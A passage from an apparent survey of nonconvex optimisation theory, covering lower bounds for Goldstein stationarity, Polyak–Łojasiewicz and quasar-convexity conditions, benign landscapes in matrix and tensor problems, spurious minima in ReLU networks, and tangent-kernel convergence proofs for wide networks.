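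The function must also be 0 at every query. If one query lay directly ahead of another along w, f would have to be higher there, so w can't be too closely aligned with the line between any two queries. Earlier proofs chose w perpendicular to all the queries, which is guaranteed to be possible only when there are fewer than d queries. Kornowski's proof only requires an angle of more than about 2ε/L between w and each connecting line, or 0.04° in the example. Each pair rules out two tiny caps of directions, whose share of all directions shrinks like (ε/L)^d, up to constants inside the power. There are about T²/2 pairs, so a suitable w exists until T² is of order (L/ε)^d, which means T is of order (L/ε)^(d/2).

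Ding and Yuan (2026), in *Exponential Deterministic Query Complexity of Goldstein Stationarity*, proved a similar bound independently, using a function with an explicit formula. Let Dᵢ(x) be the distance from x to the line through the query qᵢ in direction w. Before rescaling, their function is the smallest, over all queries, of

(first coordinate of x - qᵢ) + β · max(0, Dᵢ(x) - r).

Each term is a tilted plane inside a thin tube around its line and rises steeply outside the tube. Near qᵢ, the i-th term is the smallest, because qᵢ lies outside all the other tubes, where the steep rise makes the other terms larger. Moving along w changes none of the distances Dᵢ and raises all the terms at the same rate, so the minimum of the terms rises at that rate too, even across kinks. Cutting the function off at -Δ gives it a lowest value.

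For ε < L/3, their bound is about ((L - ε)/(2ε))^((d-2)/2), or 7 × 10²⁸ in the 20-dimensional example. They also give a deterministic method that uses only function values and tries a fixed set of directions at each point. Its number of calls also grows exponentially, so exponential growth in d is the right order. When the tolerance is very loose, with ε above about 0.71L, another deterministic methodTakes a number of calls that does not depend on d. With L = Δ = 1, δ = ½ and ε = 0.8, it takes at most nine calls.

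The exponential bound holds even for functions without kinks. Kornowski averages the hard function over tiny balls, which makes it continuously differentiable without changing any answer the algorithm receives. The algorithm fails because there is no limit on how fast the gradient can change. f also has the same value at every point the algorithm queries as at the starting point, so the algorithm never finds a step that lowers f.

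*Deterministic Oracle Complexity for Goldstein Stationarity in Nonsmooth Nonconvex Optimization with Constraints* (Ding and Yuan, November 2026) extended the exponential bound to searches inside a ball, a box or a product of such sets. Bounded regions matter for ReLU networks because their losses may be Lipschitz only while the weights are bounded. The earlier functions cannot be reused directly because a boundary can create new stationary points. For instance, if all coordinates must be at least zero, a function that rises along the first axis has a minimum at the origin. Ding and Yuan therefore vary the prescribed gradients from query to query, using a known hard problem about fixed points of continuous maps.

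### A Goldstein point can be far from any minimum

Finding a Goldstein point may achieve little. Shamir warns in *Can We Find Near-Approximately-Stationary Points of Nonsmooth Nonconvex Functions?* (2020) that such a point need not be within δ of an ε-stationary point, or even resemble a stationary point. In the bowl with a hidden channel, for example, gradients on opposite sides of the bowl cancel near the apparent bottom, which makes it a Goldstein point. But the channel leads down from there, and the true stationary points are far away.

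Kornowski and colleagues used a version of this function to show that randomised algorithms may not even get close to a local minimum. Their function f is 1-Lipschitz, and every point with a subgradient of norm at most 1/100 is a global minimum. It therefore has no saddle points or spurious local minima, and it also has no downward kinks like the one in the ReLU example. Yet with probability at least 1 - 2T·e^(-d/36), for each of T queries and every δ up to 1, there is a point within distance δ of the query where f is lower by more than δ/100. A 1-Lipschitz function cannot fall by more than δ over that distance, so this drop is within a constant factor of the largest possible.

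In 1,000 dimensions, a billion queries all fail in this way with probability above 99.8%. Their function values stay at least 1 above the global minimum, although the starting value is at most 1.5 above it. In 100 dimensions, the bound already becomes uninformative at nine queries.

On a smooth function, gradient descent reaches a point with gradient norm of order 1/√T after T steps. For small enough δ, moving a distance δ from that point can lower f by at most order δ/√T, in any dimension. Functions that are only Lipschitz have no comparable guarantee, even when they have no bad stationary points.

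### Do these worst cases matter for ReLU networks?

The hard functions for deterministic algorithms are intricate. Ding and Yuan use one tube for every distinct query, so resisting 10²⁰ queries takes about 10²⁰ tubes, which may have to be extremely thin. They acknowledge that their bound allows a function's formula to be arbitrarily long and its smallest feature to be arbitrarily small. By contrast, the number of weights and training examples limits the length of the formula for a network's loss.

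The function that defeats randomised algorithms uses simpler ingredients but needs very high precision. Bisection on the last coordinate comes within about 2^(-T) of the apparent bottom after T calls, so the channel must start within that distance of the bottom or the algorithm will find it. After 25 calls, this distance is smaller than the gap between neighbouring 32-bit numbers near ½, so the ordinary computer arithmetic used in training could not represent such a channel. However, Kornowski and Shamir point out that their function combines only affine maps, projections, norms and maxima. Common regularity conditions that allow these operations therefore do not exclude it.

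The bound for deterministic algorithms does not apply to SGD, which draws its training examples at random. But SGD's randomness differs from that in the algorithm of Zhang and colleagues, which evaluates gradients at random points along each step. They tested a version of their algorithm for noisy gradients by training ResNet-20, a small image-recognition network, on the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10. After 100 passes through the data, it matched SGD with momentum and had higher test accuracy than Adam, another popular training algorithm. However, they set the momentum parameter to 0.9, and their theorem requires a value above 0.9998 for L = 1 and ε = 0.1, so the theorem does not explain this result.

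An algorithm could also use the network's formula. Jordan and colleagues consider functions given as an arithmetic circuit with M nodes. They smooth the circuit so that its gradient has a Lipschitz constant of about 2^M, then find a Goldstein point deterministically in about M/(δε³) calls. This avoids the exponential bound for unknown functions. But a circuit for a network's loss has at least as many nodes as the network has weights, so the number of calls still grows with the size of the network.

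Other theorems cover functions closer to those used in practice but don't give a convergence rate. Kornowski and colleagues cite proofs by Davis and others that stochastic subgradient methods eventually converge to stationary points on a broad class of piecewise well-behaved functions, and that, under further conditions, perturbed gradient descent converges only to local minima. The lower bound proved by Kornowski and colleagues implies that regularity and the absence of bad stationary points are not enough to turn the second result into a practical bound on the number of steps. A practical bound for ReLU networks would have to use more specific properties of their losses.

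## Which conditions on the objective restore a global guarantee?

Convexity rules out local minima that are not global, but network losses are not convex. Under some weaker conditions, gradient descent or a related method still reaches the global minimum value f*.

### A slope in proportion to the gap

The Polyak–Łojasiewicz (PL) condition requires that, for some constant μ > 0,

½‖∇f(x)‖² ≥ μ(f(x) - f*) at every point x.

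The further f is above f*, the steeper it must be. Polyak proved in 1963 that gradient descent then converges to f* at a geometric rate. Karimi, Nutini and Schmidt (2016), in *Linear Convergence of Gradient and Proximal-Gradient Methods Under the Polyak-Łojasiewicz Condition*, give a short proof. By the descent lemma, a step of size 1/L lowers f by at least ‖∇f(x)‖²/(2L). Under the PL condition this is at least (μ/L)(f(x) - f*), so

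f(x_k₊₁) - f* ≤ (1 - μ/L)(f(x_k) - f*).

After k steps, the gap is at most (1 - μ/L)^k times its initial size. If μ/L = 0.01, about 1,375 steps are enough to reduce it a millionfold, whatever the dimension.

The condition excludes saddle points and spurious minima by assumption, because wherever the gradient is zero, the inequality forces f(x) = f*. The double well and the two-weight loss ½(ab - 1)² therefore violate it for every μ.

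A PL function need not be convex. Karimi and colleagues give the example f(x) = x² + 3 sin² x, which satisfies the condition with μ = 1/32. Its second derivative, 2 + 6 cos 2x, ranges from -4 to 8, so f curves downward around x = π/2. But its slope, 2x + 3 sin 2x, is zero only at the global minimum, x = 0. With L = 8, the theorem guarantees a millionfold reduction in f within about 3,530 steps, though gradient descent started at x = 3 needs only nine.

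A PL function can also have many global minima. For example, ½(x₁ + x₂ - 1)² satisfies the condition with μ = 2 and reaches its minimum at every point on the line x₁ + x₂ = 1. More generally, the squared error ½‖Ax - b‖² of a linear model satisfies the condition, with μ equal to the smallest non-zero eigenvalue of AᵀA. Gruntkowska and colleagues list PL functions as having a unique minimum, which the first example contradicts.

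Having no bad stationary points is not enough to guarantee this rate. The function f(x) = log(1 + x²) has only one stationary point, its global minimum at 0, but its slope approaches zero as x grows, even though f keeps rising. Starting from x = 1,000 with a step size of ½, gradient descent moves about 0.001 on its first step and needs about 500,000 steps to get near 0.

A weaker condition, quadratic growth, requires only that f - f* be at least a fixed positive multiple of the squared distance to the nearest global minimum. The double well satisfies it, so it does not rule out spurious minima. Among the conditions Karimi and colleagues compare, PL and an equivalent "error bound" are the weakest that guarantee geometric convergence to f*.

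With noisy gradients and a constant step size α, the expected gap shrinks geometrically, but only down to a floor of LC²α/(4μ), where C² is an upper bound on the average squared norm of the sampled gradients. If the step size falls like 1/k, the bound on the expected gap does too.

### A gradient that points away from one minimum

Star-convexity keeps the tangent inequality of convex functions, but only for a single global minimum x*. Quasar-convexity weakens it further by a constant ζ between 0 and 1:

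ζ(f(x) - f*) ≤ ∇f(x)·(x - x*) at every point x.

Star-convexity is the case ζ = 1. The right-hand side is positive unless f(x) = f*, so the downhill direction is less than 90° from the direction to x*. A short enough step downhill therefore brings x closer to x*.

This is enough to prove a rate. A step of size 1/L changes the squared distance to x* by

-(2/L)∇f(x)·(x - x*) + ‖∇f(x)‖²/L².

By quasar-convexity, the first term is at most -(2ζ/L)(f(x) - f*). By the descent lemma, the second is at most 2/L times the fall in f during the step. If x₀ is within R of x*, f can fall by at most LR²/2 in total, and the squared distance cannot become negative. Adding up N steps gives

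f(x_N) - f* ≤ LR²/(ζN).

For L = 10, R = 1, ζ = ½ and ε = 0.01, this is 2,000 steps in any dimension, whereas a guarantee for all smooth functions takes about 10¹²⁰ calls in 100 dimensions. Danilova and colleagues call the condition weak quasi-convexity and contrast its slower convergence with the geometric rate under PL.

The function x² + 3 sin² x is quasar-convex with ζ = 0.49 but not star-convex. According to Gruntkowska and colleagues, quasar-convexity also appears in learning linear dynamical systems, a problem related to training recurrent networks.

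Most networks with hidden layers cannot have a training objective that is quasar-convex over the whole parameter space. A quasar-convex function never decreases along a straight line away from x*, so if another point on that line is also a global minimum, f must equal f* everywhere between the two. Swapping hidden units produces pairs of global minima with points of much higher loss between them, as in the two-unit network that computes |x|. The aiming condition relaxes quasar-convexity by using the direction to the nearest global minimum instead of a fixed one. This allows the global minima to form a curve but still excludes saddles.

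### When strict saddles are the only obstacle

Losses with several separate global minima usually have saddle points between them. Jin and colleagues state a condition that allows these saddles: every local minimum is global, and the Hessian has a negative eigenvalue at every other stationary point. All second-order stationary points are then global minima, so an algorithm that escapes strict saddles, such as PGD, finds a global minimum. Theorists call such a landscape benign.

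Their example is the search for the leading eigenvector of a matrix M. Take M = diag(4, 1), the matrix with 4 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and let

f(x) = ¼‖xxᵀ - M‖²,

where the squared norm is the sum of the squared entries (the Frobenius norm). Its gradient is ((‖x‖² - 4)x₁, (‖x‖² - 1)x₂), and its Hessian is ‖x‖²I + 2xxᵀ - M. The gradient is zero at five points:

| Points | f | Hessian eigenvalues | Type |
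|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) and (-2, 0) | 0.25 | 8 and 3 | Global minimum |
| (0, 1) and (0, -1) | 4 | -3 and 2 | Strict saddle |
| (0, 0) | 4.25 | -4 and -1 | Strict local maximum |

The objective's lowest value is above zero because xxᵀ has rank one and cannot match both diagonal entries of M. With small steps, gradient descent reaches a global minimum from every start with x₁ ≠ 0. Neither PL nor quasar-convexity holds, since the gradient is zero at the saddles.

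PGD returns only an approximate second-order stationary point, so a global guarantee also requires every point away from the minima to have a gradient or negative curvature larger than a fixed margin. These margins shrink as the two largest eigenvalues of M approach each other. For M = diag(4, 3.99), the lowest Hessian eigenvalue at the saddles is -0.01, so PGD with a curvature tolerance of 0.1 could stop at a saddle, though the loss there would be only 0.02 above f*.

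### Filling in a matrix

Recommendation systems use matrix completion, which estimates the missing entries of a large table, such as users' ratings of films, by assuming that the table has low rank r. Ge, Lee and Ma (2016), in *Matrix Completion has No Spurious Local Minimum*, studied d-by-d matrices M = ZZᵀ, where Z has r columns. They minimised the squared error of XXᵀ on the observed entries, plus a penalty on large rows of X.

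Their theorem assumes that the observed entries are a random sample. The probability of observing each entry must be at least proportional to 1/d multiplied by a polynomial in r, log d and constants describing Z. The theorem also assumes that the rows of Z have comparable sizes, a property called incoherence. Without incoherence, M might have a single non-zero entry, which the sample would probably miss.

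The main argument is short when r = 1 and no entries are missing. Let M = zzᵀ with ‖z‖ = 1, and let x be a second-order stationary point of ½‖xxᵀ - M‖².

1. The gradient has no component along x, which gives (x·z)² = ‖x‖⁴.
2. The curvature along z is not negative, which gives ‖x‖² + 2(x·z)² ≥ 1. Since (x·z)² ≤ ‖x‖², it follows that ‖x‖² ≥ 1/3, so x·z is not zero.
3. The gradient has no component along z, which gives (x·z)(1 - ‖x‖²) = 0. So ‖x‖ = 1, (x·z)² = 1 and x = ±z.

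Each step uses a sum over the entries of the matrix. A large random sample estimates such sums accurately, so the same steps show that x is close to ±z when entries are missing.

*No Spurious Local Minima in Nonconvex Low Rank Problems* (Ge, Jin and Zheng, 2017) extended the result to asymmetric matrices and to robust PCA, where a small share of the entries in each row and column is corrupted. For matrix completion, the required sampling probability contains the factor r⁶ (log d)/d. When r = 10, r⁶ is a million, so, ignoring constants, the theorem allows missing entries only in matrices with well over a million rows and columns.

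The guarantee also depends on random sampling. *Factorization Approach for Low-complexity Matrix Completion Problems* (2021) constructs n-by-n problems, with specially chosen observed entries, that have at least 2^(n-2r) - 1 classes of spurious local minima. For n = 100 and r = 1, this is about 3 × 10²⁹.

### How much distortion is too much?

In matrix sensing, each measurement is a weighted sum of all the entries of an unknown m × n matrix of rank r. The usual assumption is the restricted isometry property (RIP) with constant δ, which requires that, for every matrix of rank at most 2r, the average squared measurement is between 1 - δ and 1 + δ times the sum of the matrix's squared entries. Ge, Jin and Zheng show that δ = 1/20 is enough for a benign landscape. Measurements with independent Gaussian weights satisfy this condition with high probability when the number of measurements is at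 least a constant times r(m + n).

Zhang, Sojoudi and colleagues (2018) found that a larger restricted isometry constant δ can be harmful (*How Much Restricted Isometry is Needed In Nonconvex Matrix Recovery?*). In their example, which has δ = ½, three measurements of the 2-by-2 matrix diag(1, 0) are enough to recover it by solving linear equations. Yet SGD on the factored objective failed in 12.1% of 100,000 runs of 1,000 steps, because it got stuck near x = (0, 0.707), where the objective f is 1.5 rather than its minimum of 0.

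Zhang and colleagues call this point a spurious local minimum, but f is slightly lower, 1.4994, at (0.1, 0.693). The original point is therefore a saddle, though not a strict one, since its Hessian has eigenvalues 0 and 8. An algorithm that guarantees only second-order stationarity can still stop there. They also prove that true spurious minima are common. For almost any choice of a point x and a rank-one matrix, some measurements satisfy RIP with δ < 1 and make x a strict spurious minimum.

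They conjectured that every δ below ½ rules out spurious local minima, and *Sharp Restricted Isometry Bounds for the Inexistence of Spurious Local Minima* (2019) proved this for rank one. Even this threshold allows the average squared measurement to vary by at most a factor of three between matrices of the same size. Zhang and colleagues put the factor at 100 to 10,000 for measurements in real applications, or δ between 0.99 and 0.9999. Gradient methods often work on these measurements too, so the theorems explain only part of their success.

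### Phase retrieval and tensors

Phase retrieval recovers a signal x* from intensities yᵢ = |aᵢ·x*|², as in imaging systems that record the brightness of light but not its phase. The natural objective is the sum of (yᵢ - |aᵢ·x|²)². RIP would require at least order d² measurements here, so theorists use other arguments.

If there are enough vectors aᵢ, and they are Gaussian and independent of the signal, the landscape is benign with high probability. *A Geometric Analysis of Phase Retrieval* (2016) proved this for order d log³ d measurements, and *Nearly optimal bounds for the global geometric landscape of phase retrieval* (2022) reduced the number to order d log d. Whether order d is enough remains open.

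Order d measurements are enough if the algorithm searches a larger space. McRae (2025), in *Phase retrieval and matrix sensing via benign and overparametrized nonconvex optimization*, replaces the vector x with a matrix of p columns, where p is of order log d. The extra columns add downhill directions at points that would otherwise be spurious minima. In experiments with d = 50, the algorithm recovered the signal in every trial with three columns, but failed on some of the same problems with one or two.

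Real instruments do not produce independent Gaussian measurements. *Stable Recovery and Benign Overparameterized Landscapes for Phase Retrieval* (Cai, Jin and colleagues, 2026) proves the first such result for coded diffraction patterns, in which light passes through random masks before a detector records the intensity of its Fourier transform. The result requires only order log d masks, but the matrix being optimised must have order log⁵(2d) columns. For an image with a million pixels, log⁵(2d) is about 640,000. The matrix then has almost two-thirds as many columns as rows, which removes most of the computational advantage over convex methods that optimise a full d-by-d matrix.

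Tensor decomposition splits a multi-dimensional array of numbers into simple components, a step in fitting topic models and other models with hidden variables. In *Escaping From Saddle Points*, Ge, Huang and colleagues (2015) designed an objective for fourth-order tensors made of d perpendicular components. Its saddle points are all strict, and every local minimum is a correct decomposition. Reordering the components or changing their signs gives d! × 2^d equally good answers, or 3.7 billion for d = 10.

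If there are more components than dimensions, they cannot all be perpendicular, and the known guarantee is weaker. For random components, *On the Optimization Landscape of Tensor Decompositions* (Ge and Ma, 2017) proves that every local maximum whose value is more than a small fixed percentage above the objective's average is close to a global maximum. Gradient ascent therefore needs a start slightly better than a random guess for this guarantee to apply.

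### Stepping over spurious minima

In April 2026, Gruntkowska and colleagues proposed a condition called broximal alignment, which allows spurious local minima. It goes with the ball proximal point method, which moves at each step from x to a point u where f is lowest within the ball of radius t around x. The condition has two parts:

- There is a global minimum x* such that, whenever x is more than t away from every global minimum, the triangle with corners x, u and x* has an angle of at least 90° at u.
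- If x is the only lowest point in its own ball, then x is a global minimum.

The angle ensures that

‖u - x*‖² ≤ ‖x - x*‖² - ‖u - x‖².

The second part ensures that, until the method comes within t of a global minimum, any three consecutive steps cover a total distance of more than t. This lowers the squared distance to x* by at least t²/3. Starting at distance R from x*, the method therefore reaches an exact global minimum after about 9R²/t² steps. The proof does not use gradients or smoothness.

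Their example is f(x) = |x| + 10 sin x, which has infinitely many local minima, about 2π apart on each side of zero. From x = 20, gradient descent with small steps stops in the nearest valley, at x = 17.18. The ball method with radius 2π continues to the global minimum:

| Step | x | f(x) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 29.13 |
| 1 | 17.18 | 7.23 |
| 2 | 10.90 | 0.95 |
| 3 | 4.61 | -5.34 |
| 4 | -1.47 | -8.48 |

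The theorem guarantees that the method arrives within 108 steps. With radius 5, the method would stop at 17.18, because no other point within that radius is as low. The user therefore has to choose a radius that suits the spacing of the valleys without knowing where they are.

On a line, searching each ball is easy, but in d dimensions it can take exponentially many evaluations, because the ball may contain a hidden dip. Gruntkowska and colleagues acknowledge that this step "can be as difficult as solving the original problem itself". If the first ball contains a global minimum, the method finishes in one step, but taking that step means solving the global optimisation problem. The paper presents the method as a theoretical tool and suggests approximating each step, for instance by minimising a linear model of f over the ball. With an ordinary round ball, this approximation gives a gradient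 step of fixed length t, which no longer guarantees finding the lower valley.

### What each condition costs, and who can check it

In the table, R is the distance from the start to x*, and Δ is the initial gap f(x₀) - f*.

| Condition | What it assumes | Cost | Can anyone verify it before training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| PL | The squared slope is at least proportional to the gap | (L/μ) log(Δ/ε) gradient steps | Yes for linear least squares, rarely otherwise |
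| Quasar-convexity | Downhill is within 90° of the direction to x* | LR²/(ζε) gradient steps | Rarely, because x* is unknown |
| Benign landscape | No spurious minima, and only strict saddles | About LΔ/ε² PGD steps, times logarithms, for gradient norm ε | By proof, for some models of random data |
| Broximal alignment | The lowest point in each ball lies in a suitable direction | 9R²/t² ball searches, each possibly exponential in d | Rarely, because x* is unknown |

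For a benign landscape, a gradient norm of ε must also be small enough to place the returned point near a global minimum.

Oracle calls alone cannot verify the first three conditions, because they can miss dips in f. A proof must use the formula for f or assumptions about the data, and those assumptions may also be impossible to check. For example, the incoherence assumption in matrix completion depends on unobserved entries.

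The PL inequality is easier to check during training, because the convergence proof uses it only at the points gradient descent visits. If f* is known to be zero, we can compute ½‖∇f(x)‖²/f(x) at each of them. For the two-weight loss ½(ab - 1)², this ratio equals a² + b². It rises from 0.0002 to 2 along the path from (0.01, 0.01) to (1, 1). Gradient descent therefore converges geometrically once it has left the saddle, even though no single μ works for the whole plane.

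## Do neural network losses satisfy such conditions?

Neural network losses usually do not satisfy these conditions over the whole parameter space. On almost any dataset, the loss of a ReLU network has spurious local minima, which rule out both the PL condition and a benign landscape. For very wide networks, however, theorists have proved that a PL inequality holds along the training path, which is enough for convergence to f*.

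### Deep linear networks

A deep linear network multiplies its input by several weight matrices, with no activation function between them. It can compute only linear functions, but its loss is not convex in the weights. The two-weight loss ½(ab - 1)² is the smallest example. *Deep Learning without Poor Local Minima* (Kawaguchi, 2016) proves that with squared error, every local minimum of the network's loss is global and every other stationary point is a saddle. The theorem holds for any depth and layer widths, under mild assumptions about the data. *Deep Linear Networks with Arbitrary Loss* (2017) extends the result on local minima to every convex differentiable loss, provided the hidden layers are wide enough. It also shows that with a convex loss that has kinks, the network can have local minima that are not global.

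With one hidden layer, every saddle is strict, so the landscape is benign, but with more hidden layers some saddles are not strict. An example is the loss ½(abc - 1)², where a, b and c are weights. At every stationary point that is not a global minimum, at least two of the weights are zero. If a is the only non-zero weight, the Hessian has eigenvalues a, -a and 0, so the saddle is strict. At the origin the Hessian is zero, so the saddle there is not strict.

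Gradient descent leaves such a point slowly. If all the weights start at a small value t, each partial derivative is about t in size with two weights, t² with three and t⁴ with five. With a step size of ¼, the weights grow from 0.01 to 0.5 in the following times:

| Number of weights | Steps |
|---|---|
| 2 | about 18 |
| 3 | about 400 |
| 5 | about 1.3 million |

Achour, Malgouyres and Gerchinovitz (2021), in *The loss landscape of deep linear neural networks*, used the ranks of partial products of the weight matrices to determine which saddles are strict in linear networks of any depth. They also trained a linear network of depth five with Adam, starting about 10% of a saddle's norm away from that saddle. Adam quickly left the strict saddles, but it often spent many passes through the data on a plateau near the non-strict ones. Someone watching the loss could mistake this plateau for a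 global minimum.

Achour and colleagues cite proofs that gradient descent can take exponentially long to converge in a deep linear network of width one with standard random starting weights, but that it takes polynomial time if the layers are wide enough.

Kawaguchi extended the theorem to ReLU networks by assuming that each path through the network is switched on or off at random, independently of the inputs and the weights. Averaging over these random switches reduces the network to a linear one. In a real ReLU network, the inputs and weights determine which units are active, and the theorem's conclusion fails.

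### A straight line hidden in a ReLU network

Yun, Sra and Jadbabaie (2018), in *Small Nonlinearities in Activation Functions Create Bad Local Minima in Neural Networks*, proved that spurious local minima exist for almost every dataset. Their theorem covers networks with one hidden layer of at least two ReLUs, one output and squared error. It requires only that the inputs are distinct and that no linear model with an intercept fits the data exactly.

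Their construction makes every hidden unit active on every training example, so that the network behaves like a linear model. Suppose the data consists of three points (x, y): (-1, 0), (0, 0) and (1, 1). The least-squares line is x/2 + 1/3, and half its sum of squared errors is 1/12. A network with two hidden units can copy this line:

- Unit 1 computes max(0, x/2 + 4/3) and has output weight 1.
- Unit 2 computes max(0, 0·x + 1) and has output weight 0.
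- The output bias is -1.

Both units receive positive inputs at all three data points, and they still do after any small change to the weights. The network's output on the data therefore remains a straight line, and no line fits better than the least-squares one, so these weights are a local minimum. The minimum is spurious because a single unit computing max(0, x) fits the data exactly. The scaling symmetry from the first section implies that there are infinitely many such minima.

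The non-linearity can be tiny, as when h(z) is 1.001z for positive z and z otherwise. Then 1000h(x) equals 1000x + max(0, x), and a second unit whose input is positive at every data point can cancel the 1000x. Two such units can therefore still fit the three points exactly, so the local minimum at the least-squares line is still spurious.

These minima are not strict. In the example, unit 2 has output weight 0, so changing its incoming weight from 0 to 1 and its bias from 1 to 0 leaves the loss at 1/12. Unit 2 then computes max(0, x), and increasing its output weight lowers the loss. Yun and colleagues cite a proof that no spurious minimum is strict when a network has at least as many hidden units as training examples. But gradient descent cannot follow the flat path out of the minimum, because the gradient at the minimum is zero.

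*Piecewise Linear Activations Substantially Shape the Loss Surfaces of Neural Networks* (He, Wang and Tao, 2020) extended the theorem to networks of any depth whose hidden layers are wider than the output layer. The extension covers every piecewise linear activation that is not simply linear, and most common losses, including cross-entropy.

The kinks of the activation functions divide the parameter space into cells, within which each unit is active on a fixed set of examples. In *Understanding Global Loss Landscape of One-hidden-layer ReLU Networks Part 1*, Liu (2020) multiplies each unit's incoming weights by its output weight. Within a cell, a loss that is convex in the network's output is also convex in these products, so a local minimum in the interior of a cell has the lowest loss in that cell, though another cell may contain a lower loss.

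### How many spurious minima there are

Christof and Kowalczyk (2022), in *On the Omnipresence of Spurious Local Minima*, proved that if the target is not affine (linear plus a constant), a network with d parameters and k inputs has a set of spurious minima of dimension at least d - k - 1. For 10 inputs and one hidden layer of 100 units, d is 1,201 and the dimension is at least 1,190. The theorem applies to most differentiable losses and to networks of any depth with one output and at least two units per hidden layer. The activation functions must be affine on some interval but not polynomials.

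For ReLUs, the dimension is at least d - 1. If every unit in one layer is inactive on all the data, the network outputs a constant. Once that constant has its best value, small changes to the other parameters don't change the loss. A one-unit example is the loss ½(max(0, w) - 1)², which is flat for all negative w.

Such minima are easy to find, but it is harder to prove that they are spurious for every architecture. Yun and colleagues constructed better weights by hand. Christof and Kowalczyk instead used the universal approximation theorem, which states that wide enough networks can approximate any continuous function. The theorem implies that no half-space of the space of functions contains all the functions that a network of fixed size can compute. They deduced from this that the network can improve on the best linear fit.

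Training can be unlikely to end at a bad minimum even when the set of bad minima is large. For example, if each unit in a layer of 100 had an independent 10% chance of starting out inactive on all the data, the whole layer would start out inactive with probability 10⁻¹⁰⁰.

### How often gradient descent gets trapped

Safran and Shamir (2017), in *Spurious Local Minima are Common in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks*, studied how often training reaches spurious minima in a problem that seems favourable. The inputs are Gaussian, and a target network produces the correct outputs by summing several ReLUs with perpendicular unit weight vectors. A second network, also a sum of ReLUs, is trained to match the target and can do so exactly. The objective is the expected squared error over all inputs, so there is no finite dataset to overfit.

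For each pair of network sizes, the table gives the share of 1,000 gradient descent runs, each from a random starting point, that ended at a spurious minimum.

| Units in the target | Learner of the same size | Learner with one extra unit |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.3% | None found |
| 10 | 34.6% | 0.1% |
| 15 | 80.3% | 10.1% |
| 19 | 93.4% | 49.1% |

With two or more extra units, no run ended at a spurious minimum, though the experiments included only learners with up to 20 units. Even one extra unit made a large difference in the smaller networks.

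A run that stops with a small gradient does not prove that a minimum exists. Safran and Shamir therefore checked each stopping point using exact arithmetic. Suppose the gradient norm there is at most ε, the smallest Hessian eigenvalue is λ > 0, and B bounds the third derivatives nearby. At distance t in any direction, f changes by at least

-εt + λt²/2 - Bt³/6.

If ε is small enough, this is positive for some small t. The function is then higher everywhere on a sphere around the point than at the point itself, so there must be a local minimum inside the sphere. For six units, the smallest eigenvalue was about 0.0047 and the minimum lay within about 10⁻⁷ of the stopping point. They used this argument to prove that spurious minima exist for every size from 6 to 20 units. The result also holds in higher input dimensions, and for most randomly chosen target networks when the dimension is high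 enough.

The spurious minima are only slightly worse than the perfect solution. With six units, the loss at the spurious minimum is 0.025, whereas always predicting the average output gives a loss of about 1.02. With 20 units, these losses are 0.033 and 3.4.

### From the tangent kernel to a PL inequality

For wide networks, the positive results rely on a matrix called the neural tangent kernel (NTK). Suppose there are n training examples. Let gᵢ be the network's output on example i, yᵢ the target and rᵢ = gᵢ - yᵢ the error. The squared loss is

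f = (1/(2n)) · (r₁² + ... + r_n²).

The kernel K is the n-by-n matrix with entries K_ij = ∇gᵢ·∇gⱼ, where the gradients are with respect to the parameters. By the chain rule, ∇f = (1/n)(r₁∇g₁ + ... + r_n∇g_n). Squaring this gives

‖∇f‖² = (1/n²) r·Kr ≥ (λ/n²)‖r‖² = (2λ/n) f,

where λ is the smallest eigenvalue of K. This is the PL inequality with μ = λ/n and f* = 0. If λ stays above a positive constant along the path, gradient descent with a small enough step size converges to zero loss at a geometric rate.

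The eigenvalue λ is positive exactly when the n output gradients are linearly independent, which requires at least n parameters. For the two-weight loss ½(ab - 1)², K is the single number a² + b², which is zero at the saddle a = b = 0.

At the spurious minimum in the three-point example, both hidden units are active on all the data, so each component of the output's gradient is a linear function of the input plus a constant. The three gradients therefore span only two dimensions, so K has no inverse and λ = 0. Every stationary point with non-zero loss has λ = 0, so a proof that λ stays positive also proves that training never reaches such a point.

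### Why the early proofs needed enormous networks

A network with random starting weights often has a positive λ, but training changes the weights and therefore K. Early proofs dealt with this by showing that the weights hardly move. In the limit of infinitesimally small steps, the PL inequality bounds the length of the whole path by √(2f₀/μ), where f₀ is the starting loss. If λ starts at λ₀ and never falls below half that value, the length is at most

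2√(nf₀/λ₀).

With standard starting weights, λ₀ grows in proportion to the width m, the number of units in each hidden layer. Suppose n = 1,000, f₀ = 1 and λ₀ = 0.1m. With m = 10,000, the weights move a distance of at most 2, while the norm of a hidden layer's weights is of order 100. With m = 1,000,000, they move at most 0.2, while the norm is of order 1,000. If K changes little over that distance, λ stays above λ₀/2, which justifies the assumption used to bound the path.

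*Large-Time Analysis of the Langevin Dynamics for Energies Fulfilling Polyak-Łojasiewicz Conditions* (2025) explains why K changes so little. In a ball of fixed radius around the starting point, the second derivatives of the outputs with respect to the parameters tend to zero as the width grows. The outputs become almost linear in the parameters, so the squared loss becomes almost a linear least-squares problem. The loss satisfies a PL inequality inside the ball, though not necessarily elsewhere.

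The proofs had to bound the worst-case change in K, and the first bounds were loose. *Global Convergence in Deep Networks via the Second Law of Thermodynamics* (Tsipory, Gaash et al., 2026) lists the widths that earlier proofs required. The last column gives these widths for a dataset the size of CIFAR-10 (50,000 images of 3,072 numbers each), leaving out constants and logarithms.

| Network and algorithm | Year | Width | Width for CIFAR-10 |
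|---|---|---|---|
| Deep, SGD | 2019 | n²⁴ | 6 × 10¹¹² |
| Deep, SGD, improved analysis | 2019 | n¹⁷ | 8 × 10⁷⁹ |
| Deep, gradient descent | 2019 | n⁴ | 6 × 10¹⁸ |
| Deep with one very wide layer, gradient descent | 2020 | n² | 2.5 billion |
| One hidden layer, gradient descent | 2021 | n^(5/3)/(number of inputs) | 22,000 |

Ordinary hardware can handle the width in the last row, but the theorem covers only one hidden layer. In all these proofs, the weights also stay close to their starting values, which theorists call lazy training. In this regime the network behaves like a linear model with fixed features, whereas practical networks learn new features during training.

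Mean-field theory allows features to change during training. It divides the output by the width m instead of √m and describes the hidden units as a probability distribution that changes as the network trains. According to *Global Convergence and Error Propagation in Neural Gradient Flows* (2026), mean-field global convergence results require infinite width and usually give no rate for a finite network. *Block Coordinate Descent for Neural Networks Provably Finds Global Minima* (2025) adds that most of these results cover only two or three layers. Its own guarantee covers any number of hidden layers, but it applies to an algorithm that updates one block of weights at a time. Many bounds on the difference between a finite network and its infinite-width limit grow exponentially with training time.

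### Using noise to keep the kernel well behaved

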